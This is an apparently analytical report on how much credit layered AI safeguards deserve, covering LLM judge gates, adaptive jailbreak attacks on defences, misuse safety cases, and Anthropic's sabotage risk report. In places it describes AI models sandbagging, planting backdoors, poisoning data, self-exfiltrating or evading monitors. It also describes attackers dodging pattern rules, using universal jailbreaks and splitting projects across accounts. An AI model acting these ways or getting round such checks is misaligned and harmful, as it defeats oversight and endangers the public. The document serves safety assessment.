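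Counting escalations as catches had favoured the GPT-5.5 judge, which escalated most, and counting them as misses changed five results. The judge had seemed by far the most accurate, with only 8 misses, but adding its 47 escalations brought the total to 55 and made it about as accurate as the others. Its low correlation with the other judges rose to the level of their correlation with each other. Its apparent advantage as a judge from a different company halved. When it was added to the other three judges, it caught 13 more dangerous actions instead of 21. Finally, on one part of the test set, stacks containing the rule layer had been significantly better than stacks made only of judges in 6 of 12 pairings, and they became significantly better in all 12.

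The table shows the credit factor that each layer would earn when added to the Opus judge, calculated from Yang's counts.

| Layer added to Opus | Promised factor, escalations as catches | Observed factor, escalations as catches | Promised factor, escalations as misses | Observed factor, escalations as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 70 | 9.8 | 10 | 2.3 |
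| Haiku judge | 9.5 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Sonnet judge | 5.9 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

The promised factor assumes that safeguards fail independently. A developer that made this assumption and counted escalations as catches would credit the GPT-5.5 judge with a factor of 70. If nobody handled the escalations and the actions went ahead, the actual factor would be 2.3.

How to count an escalation depends on whether the action waits for a person's approval. An unanswered alert stops an action that has to wait, but not one that goes ahead while the alert is in a queue. Even when the action waits, the agent's user may press the reviewer to approve it quickly.

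Let *h* be the share of escalations on dangerous actions that end with the action stopped in time. On its own, the GPT-5.5 judge then earns

credit factor = 560 / (8 + 47 × (1 − *h*))

This gives 70 if reviewers stop every escalated action, about 18 if they stop half and about 10 if they stop none. An assessor should therefore count as catches only the share of escalations for which records or exercises show that the response works. Alerts that nobody handles should not count unless the system holds the action by default.

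Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study gives no value for *h*. Yang recommends reporting results both ways when a layer often escalates. *h* may also fall as a judge becomes more cautious. Most actions in live use are harmless, so reviewers' workload depends mainly on how many of those the judge escalates. A judge that refers every doubtful action to a person could raise the detection rate but overload the reviewers, who would then handle a smaller share of alerts in time.

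### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang summarises each stack as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the average miss rate of the layers in the stack. The average is a geometric mean, *g*, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The formula is

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

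When escalations count as catches, the Opus and Haiku judges have a *g* of 0.105 and a joint miss rate of 0.052, so the pair is equivalent to 1.32 independent layers. One judge alone gives a credit factor of 9.5, and two independent judges would give 90. This pair gives 9.5^1.32, or about 19.

Two layers can score well above 1 even when the second adds nothing. Suppose the first layer misses 1 per cent of cases and the second misses 50 per cent, including everything the first misses. The joint miss rate is still 1 per cent, but *g* is about 7 per cent, so the formula gives 1.74 layers. Yang calls this lowest possible value the floor and reports it beside each result. The floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates and rises as the rates move apart.

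When escalations were counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer paired with one judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. Two layers that fail independently would be worth 2. The pairs that included the rule layer were close to that value, while the pairs of judges were much nearer to their floors.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. Yang gave the rule layer an extra set of rules for cloud services, which cut its misses by a fifth. But when Yang added this improved layer to stacks of three judges, it caught no more of their misses than the old one had. The judges already stopped nearly all the actions that the new rules caught. A cruder list of 50 patterns, which missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions, still caught a few that three judges had missed.

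A monitor could improve in the same unhelpful way if its developers trained it only on dangerous requests that the evaluation already covered.

### Limits of the rule layer's result

Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but could not establish that they were independent. The planned test divided the odds that one layer misses a case the other missed by the odds that it misses a case the other caught. A pair passed only if the true ratio was between one half and two with high confidence. None of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge passed, and for three of them the sample was too small to pass even if the misses were unrelated. All four passed a looser test, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were clearly related, so Yang rejected that test.

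The rule layer also had an advantage on most of the test set. Yang had developed it in earlier work and tuned it on one of the three collections of actions. For another collection, the developers added rules when a case exposed a gap, then kept the case in the collection. The rule layer missed about 6 per cent of dangerous actions in each of these two collections. In the third, which covered cloud systems and other areas that the default rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9 per cent).

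Adding a layer that misses 52.9 per cent of cases reduces overall misses by a factor of only 1.9, even if its misses are fully independent. On unfamiliar material, the rule layer would therefore help about as much as the second judge did on the whole test set. Evaluations are most likely to miss threats that nobody anticipated, and fixed rules are weak on those too.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on risky commands collected by another research team. All four missed most of these commands. On this set, pairs of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between their floors and independence, though still closer to independence than pairs of judges.

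Nobody in the study tried to defeat the gates. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them and word it to mislead the judge. Yang says a result near 2 gives no assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that both layers miss.

The judges changed during the tests. Yang requested Opus 5 throughout, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was one field in the log. The version can greatly affect the results. The Sonnet 5 judge missed 95 dangerous actions, whereas Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate run. Other conditions differed between the runs, but Yang attributes most of the difference in misses to the version. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. A developer whose monitor relies on a model that can change needs to log the version on every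 call. The overlap was more stable than the miss rates, as pairs of judges shared many of their misses in every run.

### Seven defences against jailbreaks

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker. They protected a language model with seven defences and ran automated attacks that used knowledge of the defence in place to adapt to it. One defence was a guard model, a separate AI classifier that checks prompts and responses. Two others monitored the protected model's internal activity. The rest included filters for unusual text, an added instruction to encourage refusal, and a method that alters the prompt several times and takes a majority vote over the responses. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and counted a breach when the protected model gave a harmful answer.

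An adaptive attacker makes overlap harder to define, because the prompt that defeats one defence may fail against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured three quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability** records whether an attacker who can write a new prompt for each defence gets the same harmful requests past both.
- **Failure on the same prompt** records whether one prompt gets past both defences. The formula for the joint miss rate applies to this quantity.
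- **The breach rate of the assembled stack** records how often an attacker succeeds against all the defences running together.

None of these can replace the others. For example, two defences might both be vulnerable to the same request, but only through different prompts, so that each defence would catch the prompts that get past the other.

To interpret the first quantity, the researchers needed to know how much agreement there would be with no defence present. They ran the same attack three times on the unprotected model, from different random starting points, and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Correlations between pairs of defences ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. No pair was clearly more correlated than repeated runs of the attack on the unprotected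 model.

Much of this agreement came from differences between the requests. The model answered some far more readily than others, and the easy ones tended to succeed whichever defence was in place, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software. Differences in difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the correlation by one method and 83 per cent by another. In Yang's study, difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. Neither study could determine how much of the remainder came from similarities between the safeguards.

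Uncertainty about why the layers fail together matters more for choosing which defences to combine than for deciding how much credit to give them. If two layers miss the same cases, the second adds little, whether they miss them because they share a design or because the cases are hard.

The test on shared prompts revealed a simpler reason for overlap, which is that some defences blocked almost nothing. Of the 800 prompts that the attacks had produced, two defences blocked none, and two others blocked 7 and 30. The two that blocked none had a correlation of 1 because neither had any effect on those prompts. The researchers noticed this because they had also run the prompts on the unprotected model and got the same answers. Anyone comparing an evaluation with a monitor would need a similar check that the monitor was changing outcomes.

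When the researchers attacked six defences together, leaving out the guard model, 57 per cent of attempts succeeded. Multiplying the six separate breach rates predicts about 14 per cent. Counting only the requests that had got past every defence separately allows for overlap, but still predicts only 47 per cent. The best single defence let through 65 per cent of attempts, and the unprotected model 74 per cent. The credit factor for the six defences together was therefore about 1.3 (74 divided by 57).

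The defences also interfered with ordinary use. With all seven running, the model refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that it had answered when each defence ran alone. Testing the defences separately could not have revealed those 23 refusals.

### The guard model under two attacks

Under the main attack, the guard model let through 3 per cent of attempts, compared with 74 per cent for the unprotected model. That is a credit factor of about 25, which suggested that the guard was the only defence worth keeping. A second kind of automated attack got past the guard in 19 per cent of attempts, even though it tested about one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts and was less successful than the main attack against every other defence.

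The second attack succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts on the unprotected model and 19 per cent on the guarded one, so the guard reduced the success rate by a factor of about 1.2. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard was still useful because 81 per cent of attempts failed, but 78 per cent would have failed without it. The factor of 1.2 may be too low, because attacks on the guarded model began with prompts from the attack on the unprotected one and then searched further. Still, a developer that had measured only the first attack could have claimed about twenty times too much credit for the guard.

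The researchers conclude that a defence's measured strength is specific to the combination of defences, attacker and protected model tested. The study used two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, with about 7 billion parameters each, and tested only single prompts, not longer conversations. Its percentages therefore do not indicate how well the safeguards on current frontier models work.

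The weak models were chosen deliberately, because correlation can be measured only if defences sometimes fail. Llama-2 refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna, and the main attack on it succeeded for only about 15 of 100 requests even with no added defence. The measured correlation then varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between two runs, which made comparisons between pairs of defences meaningless. Developers with strong safeguards will face this difficulty more severely, because they may see too few failures to tell whether their layers fail together. Butler and Finelli described the same problem for highly reliable software.

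### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Some overlaps have to be judged by reasoning because the failures have not happened yet. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) reason this way about seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing a model to behave safely. They begin with an example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

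Dung and Mai then list seven conditions that could defeat a technique, including a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, collusion between AI systems, and safety training that leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations. They ask whether each condition would be a problem for each technique.

The techniques that are easiest to add to current models share most of their weaknesses. Training on ratings from other AI systems and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are each vulnerable to six of the seven conditions, and training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the same six. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process all three share. They find less overlap between AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations. Dangerous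 behaviour in new situations threatens six of the seven techniques.

The analysis identifies possible common causes of failure but cannot show how correlated the failures are. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to a condition that is very unlikely, or one may nearly always survive it while the other nearly always fails. Dung and Mai call their work exploratory, and some of their judgements are unsettled. For example, they write in their discussion that deception and collusion may be problems for iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI systems, but they mark it as free of both in their summary table.

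They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they describe as promising additions because both differ from the techniques in the study. That difference may help, but a model that pretends to share its developers' goals could still defeat an evaluation and a monitor together.

### An evaluation and a monitor never see the same input

Yang tested every gate on the same actions, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every defence on the same harmful requests. Both studies compare safeguards that operate while a model is in use. An evaluation runs before release and a monitor runs after it, and they never see the same input, so nobody can simply count the inputs both missed.

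A short search found no study that measured how often an evaluation and a monitor miss the same dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* comes close in its timing, because it uses tests before release to predict a model's behaviour after release. The researchers had a new model respond to past user conversations and measured how often it misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any data from real use.

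This method compares rates of misbehaviour before and after release. It does not compare the cases that an evaluation missed with those that a monitor missed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI uses the same measurement both times. If that measurement cannot detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, both rates will omit it and may still agree closely.

The closest measured analogue comes from software that AI agents write for routine tasks. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) asked agents to write and improve programs that played video games, managed computer servers or compiled reports. In some formats, the agent also wrote checks to detect when the program's assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment so that some programs failed. The checks from OpenAI's Codex agent missed 52 to 89 per cent of the failures in four of the five domains and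 caught all eight in the fifth.

A separate monitor, trained on records of normal runs, missed 18 per cent or less in three of those four domains and 61 per cent in the fourth. But it reacted to almost any change, and in those first three domains it raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where the program still worked.

The agents had written the checks on their own work, much as a company chooses both its evaluations and what its monitor looks for. But using the same agent for both did not make shared failures inevitable. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back only if a check broke, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69 to 6 per cent in one domain and from 95 per cent to zero in another. Three open models given the same information still missed at least 84 per cent. The programs were ordinary task software, so the study gives no miss rate for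 dangerous capabilities.

A direct measurement could follow Alotaibi and Ahmed's shared-vulnerability test, with dangerous tasks in place of harmful requests. Evaluators would record which tasks they could not get the model to do. A second team, working separately, would attempt to get the model to do those tasks, and the monitor would check that team's successful attempts. The monitor's conditional miss rate would be the share of those successes it failed to flag. As a control, a third team's evaluation would show how often two evaluations miss the same tasks, and so whether the monitor was any better than testing again.

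The monitor would probably miss only a small number of tasks. If the second team succeeded on 12 tasks and the monitor flagged 10 of them, the 95 per cent interval for the monitor's miss rate would run from about 2 to 48 per cent. Even with full coverage and an immediate response, the credit factor could be between 2 and nearly 50.

The result would also go out of date as the evaluation improved. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a study of AI judges that check whether robots completed a task, explains that a fixed judge's conditional miss rate can change because the remaining failures are different. Suppose an evaluation misses 100 dangerous uses and the monitor misses 20 of those, which gives a credit factor of 5. Better testing then finds 50 of the 100, all of which the monitor was already catching. The same 20 still get past both, so the monitor's factor falls to 2.5.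 A developer still using the old factor would expect only 10 to get through.

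## A 2025 safety case that credits safeguards and response against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use tests it can already run to estimate the remaining risk of releasing a capable model, without waiting for someone to measure how often evaluations and monitors fail together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerns an imaginary developer, so it offers a method and example figures but no measurements of a real product.

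Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers cannot tell from a safeguard test alone how much resistance is enough. The safety case therefore converts the test results into expected harm per year.

### The threat and the risk threshold

The case begins with a model that is already over the capability limit, so without safeguards it would give real help with some path to large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, *T*, making the model about as risky as a weaker one without safeguards. The developer can express *T* in deaths or financial damage, and the researchers leave its value open.

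The safety case defines the attacker as a novice who works alone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must also show that the model could not raise this class of risk above *T* in any other way, for example by helping experts. To show this, the developer relies on experts' reading of the capability evaluations, so a capability that the evaluations missed could undermine the case at this first step.

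The imaginary developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests. One classifier screens each request and another screens each answer. Both immediately block harmful material and log the incident. Users must prove their identity. The developer suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it updates the model and classifiers using the jailbreaks it has found.

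### Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of an attack. The developer then pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain the answers. Its members may reword or split requests, start with the easiest ones, and use anything a novice could find or buy. Each answer receives a score between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A curve for each member shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

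The developer wants these curves to overstate how easily a novice would succeed. It therefore hires contractors who are better at this than novices, pays them a bonus for success, and gives them no shares in the company. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

Banning accounts during the main evaluation would leave the red team less time to look for jailbreaks and make its results more erratic. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells members when it would have banned them, and adds hours to their times to account for the bans. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

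During the evaluation, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. A novice who finds a jailbreak may get only a few useful answers before the next daily update, but a red-teamer could work through the whole list of requests in that time. The limit of three is based on a judgement that novices wouldn't benefit from more answers than that in a day.

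### From hours to expected harm

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates expected harm per year as

expected harm = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that a novice who spends time *t* will succeed. The average is over the time that different novices are willing to spend before they give up. The developer calculates this harm with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, or added risk, which must stay below *T*. (The printed equation for the first calculation contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, which seems to be a misprint.)

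Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day when nothing blocks them, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

*p* with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p* without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*

The novice makes the same progress but takes longer, and more of them give up before they succeed.

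In an invented example, novices make ten attempts a year and the safeguards double the time each stage takes. Someone who persists for six months then gets only as far as they would have in three months without them.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
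| 6 months | 30% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1.6% | 6% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.34% | 1.5% | 0.47% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0.047 |

The assistant adds 0.116 successes a year without safeguards and 0.013 with them. If the developer sets the threshold *T* at 0.02, the model alone exceeds it almost sixfold, but the developer can release it with safeguards. The credit factor for the added risk is about 9.

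Suppose that refusals and classifiers alone would lengthen an attempt by half, and that bans account for the rest of the delay. Without bans, the chances of success would be about 0.3, 0.9 and 3.2 per cent for the three groups, and the added risk would be 0.043, more than twice the threshold. Bans cut that risk by a factor of about 3.3, to 0.013, which is below the threshold. The company uses its monitoring records to decide whom to ban, so under these assumptions it could release this model only with monitoring.

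The estimate still depends heavily on the capability evaluation. If the evaluation understated the model's capability and the true chances of success with the assistant are twice those in the table, the added risk with safeguards is 0.060, nearly five times the original estimate and three times the threshold. The safeguard evaluation would not reveal the mistake, because it compares each answer with what the same model would say without safeguards. The method can therefore show how far monitoring offsets a measured capability, but it gives much less support for using monitoring to cover an error in that measurement.

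### Which figures come from tests

Most inputs to the model are judgements. The table gives the basis for each one.

| Quantity | Value in the safety case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Novice's money | Under $30,000 | Definition |
| Shortest attempt | Two weeks | Definition, and an assumption about how fast a novice could succeed |
| Attempts a year, damage per success, time before giving up | Left to the developer | Expert estimates |
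| Chance of success without safeguards | Left to the developer | Expert estimates informed by capability evaluations |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Left to the developer | Red-team results, extrapolated |
| Time added by a ban | Left to the developer | Red-team results, adjusted by experts |
| Interval between updates | 24 hours | Design choice |
| Time to correct a dangerous deployment | One month | Arbitrary placeholder |
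| Time before a universal jailbreak pushes risk over *T* | Three months | Simulation with example inputs |

Only the two evasion times would come mainly from tests of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call the whole thing a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn developers to be careful when a conclusion depends heavily on its details. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious. Too much caution, however, would lead to evaluations that keep raising false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

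The safety case assumes, among other things, that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in use. In May 2025, the researchers supported this partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to defend that judgement again for each later model. The case also assumes that safeguards stay in place throughout the deployment. This assumption did not hold at Anthropic, where filters did not run on some contractor traffic for eleven months.

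### Counting the same ban twice

The red team's hours already include the effect of bans, so the developer must not count that effect again. In the invented example, bans cut the added risk by a factor of 3.3, and the estimate of 0.013 already reflects this. An assessor who noticed that the company bans suspicious accounts might mistakenly lower the estimate to 0.004.

Suppose the next model's added risk, with every safeguard included, is 0.05, which is two and a half times the threshold of 0.02. An assessor who made the mistake of dividing by 3.3 again would report 0.015 and approve the release.

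The same applies to blocking. If red-teamers had to get their requests past a classifier, their results already reflect its detection rate. A developer may credit a monitor separately only if the red team worked without it. Even then, the relevant figure is the share of the team's successful jailbreaks that the monitor would have caught.

Repairs are harder to separate because daily updates ran during the main evaluation, so the curves already include their effect on jailbreaks that red-teamers found themselves. The curves do not cover new jailbreaks that appear after release and spread among users. A developer can claim credit for responding quickly to those if its risk estimate also includes them. Otherwise, the estimate contains no risk from new jailbreaks for the response to reduce.

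The payments for reported jailbreaks create a similar problem because they are both a safeguard and a source of evidence. A month with few reports may justify a lower estimate of how easily people evade the safeguards, but the developer should not lower the estimate again because the payment scheme exists.

### When a bypass becomes public

More people attack a model after release than before, and some of them share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore add three policies. The developer releases the model only if its estimated risk is below *T*. The red team keeps working after release, with access to the same websites and black markets as attackers. If the team's results imply that risk will exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

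To test whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. Novices start their attempts at different times, and when the jailbreak appears, each continues from where they are at a faster pace. With the example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold because most novices still had a lot of work left when the jailbreak appeared. If an attack took only a few days, a month would be far too slow, and the researchers leave such threats as an open problem.

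If attempts start evenly through the year, as the uplift model assumes, the share that starts while a jailbreak is open is proportional to how long it stays open. That share is 14/365, or about 4 per cent, for a jailbreak open for 14 days, and about 16 per cent for one open for 60 days. The jailbreak will also help attempts that are already under way when it opens, but for only part of their length.

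We can add this to the invented example by assuming that exposed attempts carry the full risk of a model without safeguards and the others carry the usual risk:

added risk = 0.013 + (days open / 365) × (0.116 − 0.013)

The added risk of 0.013 is well below the threshold of 0.02, but it assumes that the safeguards always work as well as they did in the test. One 14-day jailbreak raises the risk to about 0.017, still below the threshold, and a 60-day jailbreak raises it to 0.030. The risk reaches the threshold at a total of about 25 jailbreak days a year, so two 14-day jailbreaks would take it just over.

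This calculation probably overstates the harm from projects that take many months, because two weeks of unrestricted access can't replace months of practical work. It could also understate the harm. The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak does not lead more people to try, although the publicity might. The uplift model also assumes that novices gain little from extra requests in a day. If they could collect months' worth of answers while the jailbreak was open, they would still have those answers after it was closed.

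The imaginary developer updates its safeguards daily, so most of a 14-day delay would be spent finding the problem or a repair that works. The developer relies partly on its output classifier to identify jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gets past the classifier, the developer must wait for the red team, a paid report or a public post to reveal it. An assessor should therefore measure response time from when the jailbreak first works, because measuring from the first alarm would leave out the cases in which monitoring performed worst.

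### Large and small increases in failures

How quickly monitoring detects a change also depends on its size. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) studies delegation contracts, which permit an organisation to use an AI system only while its failure rate stays within a declared limit. One of the paper's simulations follows 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each. The system fails on 2 per cent of the first 1,000 tasks in each stream, and then its failure rate rises. If the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback that fails on 1 per cent of tasks takes over.

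When the rate rose to 20 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 tasks on average. Mean failures per stream fell from 219.9 without monitoring to 40.6 with it. When the rate rose only to 8 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm in 45 per cent of streams, and those alarms came after 490 tasks on average. Mean failures per stream fell only from 100.2 to 84.1.

About 20 failures in each stream came before the rise, when the monitor had nothing to detect. Excluding these, monitoring cut failures from about 200 to 21 after the large rise and from about 80 to 64 after the small one, so the credit factors are nearly 10 and about 1.25. A developer that tested its monitor only against a large rise would claim about eight times the credit it should for a small one.

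The small rise still quadrupled the failure rate, but the monitor was slow to detect it because it needed many tasks to tell a real rise to 8 per cent from a run of bad luck. Catastrophic misuse would be far rarer than these failures, so a developer could not learn from successful attacks that the rate had risen from, say, 0.013 to 0.03 a year. The developer would have to watch for earlier signs, such as flagged requests or new jailbreaks, and would need evidence of how well those signs predict harm.

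Acting on an alarm also causes some loss for each task given to the fallback. After the small rise, monitoring made the total outcome worse once that loss exceeded about 7 per cent of the loss from a failure. After the large rise, the threshold was 19 per cent. A company might therefore hesitate to restrict a popular model over a weak signal, which would lengthen the delay further.

Monitoring was easier in the simulation than in practice because the monitor immediately received an accurate report of whether each task had failed. deVadoss used only synthetic data, so the credit factors do not apply to any actual monitor.

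### Projects spread over harmless-looking requests

Someone can divide a harmful project into parts that each have an ordinary use and put the results together elsewhere, so that no single request or answer looks harmful. An evaluation or a monitor that judges requests one at a time may miss such a project.

The monitor can do better if it sees the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on conversations in which a simulated user divided a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests to an AI agent. When false alarms were limited to 10 per cent of harmless conversations, most monitors flagged 78 to 96 per cent of the harmful ones. But only 14 to 50 per cent of the harmful conversations were first flagged between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal.

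Nearly all the other flags came before the agent had committed to anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues give no credit for these, because blocking at that point would often interrupt legitimate work. The lower figures don't mean that the monitors missed the rest, and an early flag could still prevent harm if the company responded well. But a reviewer who opened a case flagged this early would often find only preparation and might dismiss it.

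A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would also be hard to sustain, because a service with a million harmless conversations a day would produce 100,000 false alarms. The company would have to make the monitor less sensitive or leave many alarms unread, and either would reduce the credit the safety case could give the monitor. The test conversations were also synthetic, and the researchers say that good results on them show nothing about resistance to a deliberate attacker.

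Such an attacker could also spread the work over separate conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes pooling evidence from all of a user's conversations, but it assumes the user does not divide the work among accounts. If the user did, a monitor that reviewed each account separately could miss the project even if it worked perfectly within each one.

For the uplift model, the red team therefore needs to try whole projects as well as individual requests, and it should have several accounts if a novice could plausibly obtain them. Otherwise the evaluation will overstate how much time bans add, because a ban delays only people whose accounts look suspicious.

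### Detection in other risk models

Many estimates of misuse risk have no separate term for detection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models built from the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack. Monitoring could change any of the first three, so an assessor adding a detection term would have to check that the other estimates did not already include monitoring's effect. Experts supplied the inputs through a procedure set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact results.

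*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) does treat detection as a variable. It multiplies the chance of detecting harm in time by the chance of repairing it once detected, and reduces the expected damage by that fraction. The credit factor similarly multiplies detection by response. A capable attacker may delete logs and act before anyone can repair the damage, so the reduction is smallest where potential damage is greatest. Assessors therefore have to weight recovery rates by harm, as they do detection rates.

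*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) multiplies five probabilities to model AI agents that break out of a test environment. The fourth is that the agent keeps its access, and the fifth is that nobody detects it before it has an outside effect. Monitoring influences both, but it can be counted in both only if the fifth probability is estimated for agents that have already kept their access despite monitoring. Using the monitor's average miss rate instead would count some of the same protection twice.

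Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that open access through a public programming interface to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To keep the increase below $1 billion a year, identity checks, monitoring, refusals and protection against theft would together have to reduce harmful exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access, a combined credit factor of 68. If monitoring had to achieve this alone, it could miss no more than 1.5 per cent of the harm, including harm through channels it did not cover.

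The required factor is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the damage cybercrime causes each year, which is $500 billion with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the factor would run from about 14 to 136. The model also leaves out the ways AI helps defenders, so it may overestimate the harm.

Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure figures for different kinds of access themselves, without a source. They conclude that restricting access to vetted customers could be enough only if independent auditors confirm that the safeguards reduce exposure as far as required. The auditors would need to measure how often users get past monitoring and the rates of account theft and failed identity checks, and some of that data may not be public.

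## Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6

A developer can use monitoring to find and stop people who misuse a model. When the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, monitoring records can also be evidence that it is not inclined to. Anthropic used monitoring in both ways in February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

Anthropic plans stronger safeguards for models that could roughly replace an entry-level AI researcher. Its capability tests no longer gave a clear answer on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do this, because the model had reached the top of most of the automated ones. Anthropic had promised to assess the sabotage risk of every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements of capability. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* therefore relies partly on monitoring to support a decision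 that a capability limit might otherwise have settled.

### Eight pathways and four claims

Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, without a person directing it to, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company describes eight ways this could happen. For each one, it rates how much reassurance it takes from the model seeming unlikely to try, and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

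| Pathway | What the model would do | Lack of propensity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Often do safety research badly on purpose | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage | Tamper with a few important safety experiments or systems | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors | Plant security flaws for later models to exploit | Moderate | Moderate |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
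| Self-exfiltration | Copy model weights to an outside server and operate there | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rogue deployment | Run without monitoring on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine their research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Decision sabotage in governments | Distort the information that reaches officials | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic supports these ratings with four general claims:

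1. A model trained with its current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. Tests, studies of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use found no evidence that Opus 4.6 has such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. Its limited ability to reason out of sight and to carry out long plans makes ambitious sabotage very difficult while safeguards are in place.

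Anthropic is less sure about misbehaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, because its tests may never have reproduced those circumstances. It assumes that some such misbehaviour may exist and relies on monitoring and security to contain it. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

### Where monitoring lowers the estimate

Monitoring supports all four claims. For claim 1, Anthropic reasons that if Opus 4.5 had pursued dangerous goals, its wide use would have revealed signs of them, and that Opus 4.6 is similar enough for this to be reassuring. For claim 2, Anthropic studied records of early use by its own staff and, for the first time, by outside users who had agreed to share their conversations. The same records support claim 3, because a model that behaved well only in tests it could recognise would also have had to avoid slips in many real tasks to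 go unnoticed. For claim 4, monitoring is a barrier the model would have to get past to do harm.

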